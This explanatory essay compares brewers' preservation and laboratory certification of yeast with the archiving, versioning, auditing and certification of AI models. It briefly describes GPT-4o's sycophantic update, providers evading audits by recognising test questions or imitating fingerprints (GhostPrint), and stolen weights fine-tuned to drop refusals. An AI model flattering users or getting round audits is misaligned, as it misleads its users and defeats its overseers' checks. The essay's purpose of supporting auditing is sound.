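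Other large developers do not appear to have made a comparable public promise about models whose weights they keep private. When a developer publishes the weights, as IBM does with its Granite models, anyone can store a copy, so the model's survival no longer depends on the company.

### Protecting the archive from theft

Extra copies protect against loss but give thieves more places to try. If each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of theft each year, using three sites roughly triples the risk. A thief could copy 140 gigabytes in about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The original would still be there, so the developer might not notice. The stolen copy would work just as well, and without the filters the developer runs on its own computers.

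People can steal yeast too. In a comment under the article on Truman's, a reader describes an amateur brewer who wrote to breweries asking for samples of their yeast. When they declined, he swabbed their letters and tried to grow yeast from the paper. Carlsberg didn't have to worry about theft because it had given away its method and its yeast, and rivals could do no harm with either beyond brewing good lager. But someone who stole the weights of a capable model could fine-tune away its refusals and use it for cyberattacks.

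Encryption reduces this risk, but the developer then has to keep the key for as long as the archive. The developer can divide the key among five people so that any three can restore it. One dishonest person then can't open the archive alone, and the developer can still open it if two people lose their shares.

### When each model descends from the last

Weights do change when a developer trains them further. The closest thing in AI to repitching is repeated fine-tuning in which each version starts from the one before. Suppose a developer updates the pharmacy's model every month with examples about new medicines. After *n* rounds, the weights are

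*θ*ₙ = *θ*₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

where *θ*₀ is the original and each Δ is the change from one round.

A round of training on new examples can damage abilities that those examples do not exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the model loses 1% of its remaining correct answers about older medicines in each round, it will have lost about 18% after 20 rounds. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one may dismiss every small drop as chance. Comparing each version with the original as well would make the decline obvious.

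Developers can also select for a trait unintentionally, as brewers do when they harvest yeast. Brewers who collect yeast from the bottom of the vessel favour cells that clump. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update relied partly on users' ratings, which may have favoured flattery. If a developer kept the version that users rated highest every month, a model could gradually become more flattering without any single update being bad enough to withdraw.

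The brewers' remedy works well here. The developer can go back to the stored original each month and train it on all the examples collected so far. This takes more computing than training on the new examples alone, but damage from earlier rounds no longer builds up.

Restarting from the original weights is a less complete reset if last month's version wrote some of the training examples. That version's traits can pass to the new one through subliminal learning, even if the examples never mention them, provided both models started from the same initial weights. They do if the developer always restarts from the same original. A brewer would have a similar problem after pitching fresh yeast into a vessel that still held some of the old.

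Storing every version also makes it easier to trace a fault. Twenty versions of 140 gigabytes take up 2.8 terabytes. If the last one has a fault that the original lacked, the developer can test the tenth, then the fifth or fifteenth depending on the result, and so on. The developer needs at most five tests to find the round that introduced the fault, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. Large could follow the changes at Postdoc in a similar way, using samples from several repitchings.

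The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that brewers restarted from a stored stock when their yeast had changed or become contaminated. This is true of brewing, although the fresh yeast only approximates the stock. A developer who restores archived weights gets back exactly what was stored, which can undo damage to a file, a bad update or a long chain of fine-tuning. But if a model's answers change while its weights stay the same, the cause is elsewhere in the serving configuration, and restoring the weights will not help.

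## Which system answers behind a model's name

A brewery can use the right yeast and still make a different beer. The same strain makes stronger beer from a wort with more sugar, and usually fruitier beer at a higher temperature. A new vessel can also change the beer, for instance if its conical bottom favours cells that clump. The brewer knows about these changes, but a pub that buys the beer has only the name on the cask and the taste to go by.

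Like the pub, the pharmacy can't tell from the name alone exactly what it is getting, because the developer can change the weights *θ*, or the rest of the serving configuration *c*, without changing the model's name.

### New weights under an old name

When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, ChatGPT kept showing the same model name. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. Someone who asked ChatGPT the same question on Wednesday, Saturday and Monday morning could have had answers from the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a new system prompt.

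OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. It did not announce this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Even if the tests were sound, nobody could find the tested system again from its name. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name stable if it refers to the same configuration for every user and at every moment within a stated range. Their second case began at the end of December 2025 with news that people could get xAI's Grok to produce sexualised pictures of children. Regulators in several jurisdictions acted, but it remains unclear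 which version had produced the images and which one xAI replaced it with.

### Fixed weights, worse answers

Dated snapshots protect customers from new weights, but the weights are only part of the system. For six weeks in March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic had changed neither the weights nor the API, through which customers' own software reaches the models, but had changed the product built around them. On 4 March, it lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because the screen seemed to freeze while the model worked through long problems. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter. Anthropic found that this instruction, combined with other prompt changes, led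 to worse code, and removed it on 20 April.

These changes and a third fault, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April, reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. At first Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problem.

None of this broke Anthropic's promise about model IDs, because Claude Code's system prompt is part of the product. A pharmacy that used the API directly would not have noticed any change. But if it had bought a finished chat assistant from a supplier, the supplier could have made the same kind of change.

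A promise also cannot rule out accidents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three bugs sometimes made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One of them sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of that model's requests. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, which makes such faults harder to find. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, shows that the company was still finding affected models on 12 September, when it added the older Opus 3 to the list.

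### Why identical requests get different answers

A customer who repeats last week's question and gets a different answer has little reason to conclude that the system has changed, because the software normally picks each fragment of text at random. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable fragment, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

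A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (fragments of text). At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

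Thinking Machines repeated the same large multiplication on an AI chip 1,000 times and got an identical result every time. It rejects the explanation, common among engineers, that results vary because the chip's many processors may finish in a different order each time and so add numbers in a different order.

The order of addition depends instead on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together as a batch. In a large batch, each processor can compute a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, some processors would be idle, so the software splits each long sum among several of them and adds the partial results. As in the earlier example of adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice, a different order can change the rounding. The pharmacy's customer may therefore get a different answer only because more people are using the service.

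Rounding differences have no particular tendency to make an answer better or worse, so they don't imply that answers get worse at busy times. In its account of the 2025 faults, which the programmer Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and rounding differences are compatible with that denial.

Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that every sum runs in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a trial with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers, although the company had not put much work into making it fast.

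### What 69,600 identifiers can tell a customer

Some model developers send more than a name with each answer. OpenAI's API has returned a code called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration that served the request. OpenAI advised API users to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether customers could use this code as a stable reference. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent requests to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated snapshots. Each measurement consisted of 100 requests with one fixed prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. All requests came from the same account and internet address, so only the time varied on the researchers' side. They collected 11,600 codes for each name, or 69,600 in all.

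| Model name | Different identifiers | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

The last column also limits how often two requests can match. If identifier *i* has a share *p*ᵢ and the commonest has a share *m*, the chance that two requests picked at random from the record have the same identifier is

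Σ *p*ᵢ² ≤ *m* · Σ *p*ᵢ = *m*

Even for the steadiest snapshot, two such requests would match less than a fifth of the time.

The codes do contain some information about the model. The name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with its August 2024 snapshot, 94% of the snapshot's total. This fits OpenAI's statement that the name pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no codes with any other name.

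But a new identifier may not mean new weights or different behaviour. OpenAI has not published exactly what the identifier covers. If it changes whenever a request reaches another group of machines or slightly newer serving software, a model with fixed weights could easily go through dozens of identifiers in two months. Similarly, a brewery that labelled every cask with the vessel, hour and hose would produce many different labels for beer made with one yeast. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed the identifiers but did not measure whether the answers changed with them.

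Their data show that the code cannot confirm that the system now answering is the one a tester examined. Customers may soon lose even this clue, because OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Without a reliable identifier, customers have to judge the system by its answers, and asking the model what it is does not help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually gave their family and developer but almost never their correct size or whether the provider had quantised them. A system prompt could often make another company's model identify itself as Meta's Llama.

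Since an unchanged system can give varying answers, a test has to compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose the pharmacy has a yes-or-no question to which the original model answers "yes" exactly half the time, and it wants to detect a shift to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the significance level, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the shift, the power. The number of answers it needs is about

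*n* ≈ [(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 190

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two requirements. With one-token answers, this costs next to nothing.

The pharmacy probably knows the original split only from an earlier sample, which has its own error. In that case it needs about 390 answers from each system. If the provider sends only one request in ten to the changed model, the split moves to 51/49, and the pharmacy needs nearly 20,000 answers even if it knows the original split exactly. A difference one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many answers to detect.

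### Comparing whole answers

A long answer contains much more evidence than one word. In model equality testing, the tester sends the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are. In the version Cai and colleagues used, the similarity *k* of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The tester then calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

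MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 · E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are answers from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the service, and E stands for the average. If the service runs the same model in the same way, two answers from different sources will be as similar, on average, as two from the same source, and the result is zero.

In the yes-or-no example, two answers from the original model match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Two answers from the changed model match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One answer from each model match with probability 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.50. MMD² is therefore 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 · 0.50 = 0.02.

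With a limited sample, MMD² will differ a little from zero even if nothing has changed. The tester uses a permutation test to find how large a value chance alone can produce. The tester mixes all the answers, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffles give a value at least as high as the original value, the p-value is 0.012, so at the 5% level the tester concludes that the two systems differ.

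The test often misses small changes. Cai and colleagues used it to compare models with their 8-bit versions. For the smaller models, it detected the difference less than 20% of the time and usually only about 5%, which is also how often it would flag a model that hadn't changed. Programs trained to recognise each version's style did no better, guessing right about half the time.

A change that no test can find in ordinary text may not matter to most customers. The pharmacy still has reason to worry, because a quantised model could give one extra dangerous answer per 10,000 and look the same as the original in all of these comparisons.

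A rank-based test requires the model's weights. For each question, the tester generates, say, 100 answers with a local copy of the model, then uses the copy to score these and the service's answer, for instance by probability, and ranks all 101. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. If it runs another model, its answers tend to cluster at certain ranks, such as among the least probable. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *What the Middleman Delivers* that the tester does not need any probabilities from the service.

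Either test can flag an honest provider. Providers choose their own temperature, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, often without documenting them, and each choice shifts the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for this. A different temperature makes the whole batch of answers a little more or less surprising for the claimed model. A provider that sends some requests to a cheaper model adds a few answers that are very surprising. For each answer, the tester calculates

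*z* = Σ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ *σ*ₜ²)

where *s*ₜ is the surprise of the token at position *t*, defined as minus the logarithm of its probability under the claimed model. *H*ₜ is the average surprise to expect at that position, and *σ*ₜ² is its variance. The tester repeats the calculation for temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, keeps the one at which the scores add up to almost zero, and counts the answers with *z* above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 200 honest answers would contain such an outlier only about once in four audits. The real threshold comes from running the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the strictest limit that all of them would usually pass.

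*API-TAIL* reports results for its test on 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings, with 200 requests per audit and the substitute answering one in ten. In 13 of them, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time. In one realistic case, an earlier version of Qwen, served by Qwen's own developer, stood in for the current one under normal user settings. The test almost never detected this, even when the old version answered a quarter of the requests.

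### One-token fingerprints

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. When Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner used ten such prompts, including requests for a colour, a city and a coin flip, in each of four languages. The survey cost $34.44 in total and covered 165 models, most of which answered each of the 40 resulting questions 30 times. The frequencies of a model's answers form its fingerprint.

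To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence for each question and took the average. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of answer frequencies match and 1 if they have no answer in common. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between answers from different models. With all 40 questions, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts false ones) was 7.3%. It rose to 10.6% with eight questions, or about 120 requests, and to 23.3% with one question.

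The method is better at telling different models apart than at detecting a slight change in one model. The divergence between a 50/50 and a 60/40 split is only 0.007, while two halves of the same model's answers to a single question differed by a median of 0.075 through chance and other variation. A shift that 190 answers could reveal would therefore be undetectable in a sample of 15.

The same model can also have different fingerprints at different providers. Bruckner compared 34 such pairs, and in ten of them the two services differed more than some pairs of different models do. Even the fingerprints of GPT-4 from OpenAI and from Microsoft's Azure were 0.392 apart. Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantisation and caching among the innocent explanations.

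### How often the tests are wrong

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked model equality testing on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three that secretly used another model. Their results look very different from those in *API-TAIL*:

| Test | Source of the trial | Share of requests going to the substitute | Honest services flagged | Substitutes missed |
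|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Zhang and colleagues | All | 5% | 19% |
| Model equality testing | *API-TAIL* | One in ten | At most 0.5% | 100% |
| Rank-based test | *API-TAIL* | One in ten | At most 0.3% | 100% |
| Likelihood tails | *API-TAIL* | One in ten | At most 3.5% | 11% to 67% |
| One-token fingerprints | Bruckner | All | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the share of requests that went to the substitute, since a substitute that answers one request in ten is far harder to detect than one that answers them all. The three *API-TAIL* rows come from the same two setups, with answers of at most 30 tokens. TokenRhythm adapted the rival tests and set their thresholds so that a wide range of honest configurations would pass, which made the tests less likely to flag a substitute. Its figures are good evidence that those tests perform poorly under such conditions,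 but not that they are useless elsewhere.

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if substitution is rare. If ten of 1,000 services use a different model from the one they sell, a test with a 7.3% error rate flags about nine of those ten and about 72 of the other 990. A flag is therefore a reason to test again before accusing anyone.

A dishonest provider can also learn to recognise published test questions, send those to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Bruckner's prompts look like ordinary requests and can be reworded endlessly, although Bruckner has not yet checked whether the fingerprint stays the same when the wording changes. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some test questions, so that anyone can repeat the check, and keeping others secret and replacing them regularly. If a service still passes on the public questions but its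 answers to the secret ones change, the provider has probably tuned it to the public ones. Wu and colleagues mention another threat, GhostPrint, which trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint.

### What auditors found at resellers

Resellers have a motive to substitute models, since they can charge for one and pay for a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", their term for services that sell indirect access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not offer it. They found 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used. Most of the services were run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four have since closed.

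The team then tested eight models at each of three popular services, for 24 combinations. It used LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of specially designed questions and looks for the closest match in a database of known models. In 11 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services sold a model as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model with freely available weights. LLMmap had wrongly flagged 3% of honest services in the team's own trial, and at that rate fewer than one false alarm would be expected among 24. Error rates in real use may be higher, and a match with another model does not prove that the service runs it.

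The most worrying result for a pharmacy involves Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed LLMmap's identity check at all three services. On a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the model got about 37% right through each service, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Either the fingerprint was wrong, or the services had the right weights and something else in the serving configuration had changed. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

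Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the reseller's accuracy with the developer's. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the developer had noticeably different accuracy for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. At one cheap reseller, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 70% correctly, compared with 99% for Claude Opus 5 through Anthropic. With only 20 resellers, the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

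Passing the test was weak evidence that a reseller was honest. In simulations where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, replaced Astra for a quarter of the answers, the test raised a flag only 4% of the time. When the team retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes may be noise, since the team did not run the same retest on the official services.

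Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The extra tokens could come from a long hidden system prompt, which might also change the answers, or from a different way of counting. At one reseller, the team confirmed from the account balance that customers were paying for the extra tokens. At $5 per million tokens, an extra 60,000 would add 30 cents to each request.

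### Proof from inside the data centre

All these tests yield probabilities, and they can miss a subtle enough change. A provider can make a much stricter check possible by fixing the order of its calculations, as Thinking Machines did. An auditor with the same weights, software and type of chip can then repeat a request at temperature 0 and expect exactly the same tokens, so a single mismatch reveals a difference. But developers who keep their weights private will rarely give an auditor a copy, so they need a way to prove which model they run without sharing the weights.

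With attestation, the proof comes from the hardware. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that shields its contents from everyone, including the provider's staff. When the model loads, the hardware records hashes of the weights and software in a report that it signs. The report also identifies a key that exists only inside the protected environment and is used to sign every answer. The pharmacy, or an auditor acting for it, checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those of the tested configuration, which won't match if the provider has loaded anything else.

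A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the answer came from running those weights on the customer's question. Anyone can check the proof without being able to work out the weights from it.

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
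|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A protected machine that loaded these weights and this software produced the answer | The answer follows from the stated calculation with these weights |
| What it costs | Suitable chips, a lot of engineering and a system for managing keys, but less computing than a zero-knowledge proof | So much extra computing that it is hard to use with large models |
| Whom the customer has to trust | The chip's manufacturer, and the provider to have set up the system correctly | The designers of the proof method and of the software that checks it |

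A zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every step of the model's calculation. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 35 trillion. The proof also covers only the parts of the system that the provider includes. If the filter or the system prompt is left out, the provider can still change it unnoticed.

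Both methods can also be stricter than customers need. If each of OpenAI's identifiers had stood for a separate attested configuration, an auditor would have had to approve 37 configurations in two months for the steadiest snapshot and 163 for the dated version of GPT-4.1. Most of those changes may not have affected any answer. The provider could reduce this work by attesting to the weights, system prompt and filters separately from the parts that change every few days, but someone would still have to show that those other parts are harmless, because the bugs of 2025 arose in that kind of infrastructure.

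A reseller can also alter the question before it reaches the protected machine. The signed answer therefore has to include a hash of the question the model received, so that the pharmacy's software can check it against the question it sent. Like a signature on a file, these checks prove which system answered, but not whether it answered well.

Ristea and Mavroudis favor attestation where regulators need proof, and outside tests where researchers want to detect a change without the provider's help. Most customers today can only use outside tests, because commercial AI services lack the key management that large-scale attestation requires.

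In the meantime, developers could take the simpler step of publishing a dated log of changes to their system prompts, filters, default settings and serving software. A brewery that owns a certified strain can similarly record the wort's strength, the temperature and the vessel for every batch, so that the brewer knows where to look when a beer tastes wrong. Customers would have to take the developer's log on trust, and it would not list faults that the developer had yet to notice. But with such a log, users of Claude Code could have connected their complaints with the changes of 4 March and 16 April, and the pharmacy would know when to ask its test questions again.

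## Who certifies a strain or a model, and for how long

Few pharmacies have the staff to write thousands of test questions and judge the answers. They could take the developer's word that its model gives safe advice, but the developer has a product to sell. Another option is certification, in which a third party states that a named thing had a specified property when it was tested.

Identification establishes only which yeast or model someone has. A matching hash shows that a file is the one that was tested, regardless of the test results. A developer's own testing measures the model's properties and may be as careful as an auditor's, but the developer has an interest in the result.

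CoSAI's standard form for such statements is "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". If a statement turns out to be false, users can stop trusting A's other statements too. A doesn't have to be the developer, so an auditor can also sign findings about the model.

A signed finding describes the model as it was when A tested it, but the pharmacy wants to know about the model it is using now. Breweries had the same problem with laboratory reports on their yeast.

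### What the yeast laboratories vouched for

Within ten years of the first pure brew, almost every country had laboratories for brewers' yeast, some private and some with state support. Jorgensen lists their tasks as preparing pure yeast, running control analyses for breweries and training specialists. The laboratories included his own in Copenhagen, the Nuremberg station, which mostly served small breweries, and an institute in Chicago run by the Danish-born Max Henius and the American Robert Wahl. According to The Oxford Companion to Beer's *Wahl-Henius Institute of Fermentology*, the Chicago institute opened a brewing school in 1891 and closed in 1921, when Prohibition had nearly ended the trade.

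A laboratory that sent out a flask of pure culture vouched that the yeast was the strain the brewer had ordered and that nothing else was growing with it. It did not promise that the brewer would like the beer, and some breweries that tried Carlsberg's yeast did not like the beer it made.

Jorgensen describes a strict test for the yeast in a propagation apparatus, which had to be absolutely pure because all the brewery's later yeast came from it. The analyst put part of the sample in warm yeast extract to reveal bacteria, and grew the rest three or four times in a sugar solution with tartaric acid, then a few more times in wort. The acid solution favours wild yeast, so it had failed as a way to purify yeast, but in this test it helped to expose the smallest trace of wild yeast. Finally, the analyst tested the yeast for spores.

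For the yeast in daily use, a quicker test was enough. Near the end of the main fermentation, the analyst took a sample from the vessel, let the yeast settle and spread it on a gypsum block at 25 °C. Wild yeast usually forms spores sooner than brewing yeast, so spores after 40 hours suggested contamination. Some brewing strains form spores just as early at that temperature, so the analyst had to know the strain before choosing the test. For those strains, the analyst kept the block at 15 °C and checked it after three days.

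Holm and Poulsen found that this test could reliably detect one part of wild yeast in 200. Hansen's trials had shown that the species that cloud beer did no harm at one part in 41 and the species that makes it bitter hardly mattered below one part in 22, provided the brewery worked normally. A brewer could therefore detect an infection before it spoiled any beer.

Suppose the wild yeast was just too rare to detect, at 0.5% of the cells, and that it doubles once more than the brewing yeast in each batch, as in the earlier example. It would reach 2% after two batches and 3.9% after three, passing one part in 41 (2.4%) during the third. The brewer could therefore rely on a clean result for about two batches.

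Jorgensen thought the question had no general answer, because strains vary in how well they resist infection, fermenting rooms vary in how clean they are, and the air carries more wild yeast at some times of year. He gives no fixed interval for the laboratories' checks, though he describes the gypsum test as suitable for "continual, daily control". A brewery could test often because the test needed little more than a gypsum block, a warm cabinet and a microscope.

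The assurance also depended on how the yeast travelled. Jorgensen trusted cultures that arrived in Hansen's sealed flasks, even after a journey to Australia. Yeast sent on sterilised filter paper no longer counted as pure, and a laboratory could use it only to start a new culture. In 1889 the Prague professor Belohoubek estimated that hundreds of breweries obtained pure yeast from laboratories and that thousands more got theirs from those breweries. The yeast in those thousands of breweries originally came from a laboratory, but perhaps no laboratory had examined it since it left the first brewery. Jorgensen named pitching yeast from other breweries as the most common source of infection.

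Many of these laboratories sold the yeast they checked, so they were not fully independent. An AI auditor paid by the developer has a similar conflict of interest. In Britain, where few brewers used pure yeast, testing was more often separate from supply. The writer Alfred Barnard visited 111 breweries there in the late 1880s. Anderson reports that 36 had a decently equipped laboratory and 21 more had at least a bench with a microscope. Most British breweries, including those with laboratories, still turned to consulting chemists for expert analysis, particularly when something went wrong.

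### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis split any safety claim about a hosted model into two parts. The first is that somebody tested a particular configuration and found that it had a certain property. The second is that the model's name still leads users to that configuration. They call a claim bound if a later party can rely on the name to reach the tested system, and unbound if not.

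In their notation, *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that the name *i* leads to in circumstances *c*, such as a given date, region or type of account. If the auditor tested configuration *s*, the claim is bound over a set of circumstances *C* when

*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*

An unbound claim can still be true. If a model answered 3,000 questions safely in March, that remains a fact about the March system. But the pharmacy can't use that fact in December if nobody can check whether the model's name still refers to the same system.

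The set *C* matters because a claim can be bound for only some users. A test of a model on the developer's own service may not apply to the same model on another company's cloud, or in a country where the developer uses different filters.

Ristea and Mavroudis contrast this with ordinary software, where a public notice of a security flaw lists the affected versions. Because a published version does not change, users can check whether they have an affected one. They also distinguish names that are stable by construction, such as hashes, from names that are stable because somebody keeps a promise. Programmers mark finished releases with tags, which are meant to stay fixed, although a project's maintainers can move them. A dated model name is like a tag, because the customer relies on the developer not to change which model it refers to.

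Yeast laboratories kept a sample of each culture, so they could limit their claims to that stock. If a brewery's yeast changed, the laboratory's description still applied to the stored sample, and the brewer could order more of it. The description could hold for the strain for years, even though it was no longer reliable for the brewery's working yeast after a few batches.

### An audit, nine months later

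Suppose an auditor tests a model on 2 March. The model answers all 3,000 of a pharmacy's typical questions safely, and the auditor certifies with 95% confidence that it answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 such questions unsafely. The developer releases the model on 20 March. In December the pharmacy asks whether the certificate still holds.

The auditor first has to establish whether the developer released the same system the auditor tested. Eighteen days is enough time to fine-tune the model again or add a filter. CoSAI notes that a malicious or compromised insider could also tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and considers it worthwhile to sign the model at both points. The auditor should therefore have recorded the hash of the weights in March, along with the system prompt, filters and settings. To check that the system in use matches this record, the auditor needs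 hardware attestation. Otherwise it has to take the developer's word.

Suppose the March release matches, but the developer's log shows two later changes. In June the developer added a filter that rewrites 2% of the answers, and in September it replaced the weights with a 4-bit version.

The auditor can deal with the filter cheaply. If *p* is the old failure rate, *q* the share of answers that the filter rewrites and *p*ᶠ the failure rate among those, the new failure rate is at most

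*p* + *q* · *p*ᶠ

The auditor tests 300 questions that set off the filter and finds no dangerous answers, so *p*ᶠ is below about 1%. The total is then below 0.001 + 0.02 · 0.01 = 0.0012, or 1.2 in 1,000. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the auditor can be at least 90% confident in the bound on the total. The auditor has therefore kept the certificate almost intact with a tenth of the original work.

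This shortcut does not work for the 4-bit weights, because rounding could have altered any answer. The auditor has to rerun all 3,000 questions, and until it does, the pharmacy should treat the certificate as having lapsed in September.

The certificate could be out of date even if the system had not changed, because customers had begun to ask about other medicines. The claim would still be bound to the system, but it would concern a mix of questions that customers no longer ask.

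Without a log or attestation, the auditor would not know that there was anything to retest. Ristea and Mavroudis say the options are then to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or to treat every answer as if it might come from an uncertified system. If the auditor returns every six months and a harmful change is equally likely on any day, the pharmacy will rely on the old result for three months on average before anyone tests the changed system.

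### When people test one version and use another

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced that the model had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That score put it in second place. But the model on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, and its weights differed from the released ones. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

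The votes for the experimental version were real, and Meta's announcement disclosed that it was experimental. The score was misleading only to people who thought it described the Maverick they could download. If Meta had published a hash of the tested weights with the score, anyone with the released files could have hashed them and seen that the two hashes did not match.

Outsiders found the mismatch because they could test the released model against the one on the leaderboard. They could not do this with the version of Grok that produced sexualised images of children, and that version remains unidentified. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI correct the problem, but Ristea and Mavroudis consider the audit trail effectively broken.

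A regulator who asks today's Grok for such images and gets a refusal therefore learns little about the repair. xAI may have retrained the model, or it may have added a filter that a differently worded request would get past. To tell which, the regulator would need the faulty configuration as well as the current one. A brewer could send the laboratory a bottle of the spoiled beer.

### What the rules require after a change

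Legislators have had to decide when a changed model is different enough to need a new assessment. They have drawn the line in different places:

| Rule | What calls for a new assessment or report | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | The developer or, for some systems, an outside body |
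| EU code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A change that seriously undermines the earlier case for the model's safety | The developer, in many cases with outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one | The developer |
| US pre-release access framework | The release of a top model; any rule for later changes is not public | The federal government |

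The EU AI Act limits how long certificates last for high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine and hiring. Where an outside body has to certify a system, the certificate lasts at most five years if the system falls under existing product-safety law, as medical devices do, and at most four otherwise. The holder can renew it after a reassessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

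The Commission's July 2025 guidelines identify general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, by lineage. A model remains the same model through everything its developer does to it after the main training run starts, before or after release. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses a large amount of computation, generally more than a third of what the original training took. Two versions that answer the ibuprofen question differently can therefore be the same model in law.

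The EU's voluntary code of practice compensates for this by basing reviews on what has changed. Developers who sign it write a safety report on each model that could pose systemic risks. They must update the report before releasing a deliberate change that undermines its conclusions. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, a model's capabilities and behaviour have stayed the same.

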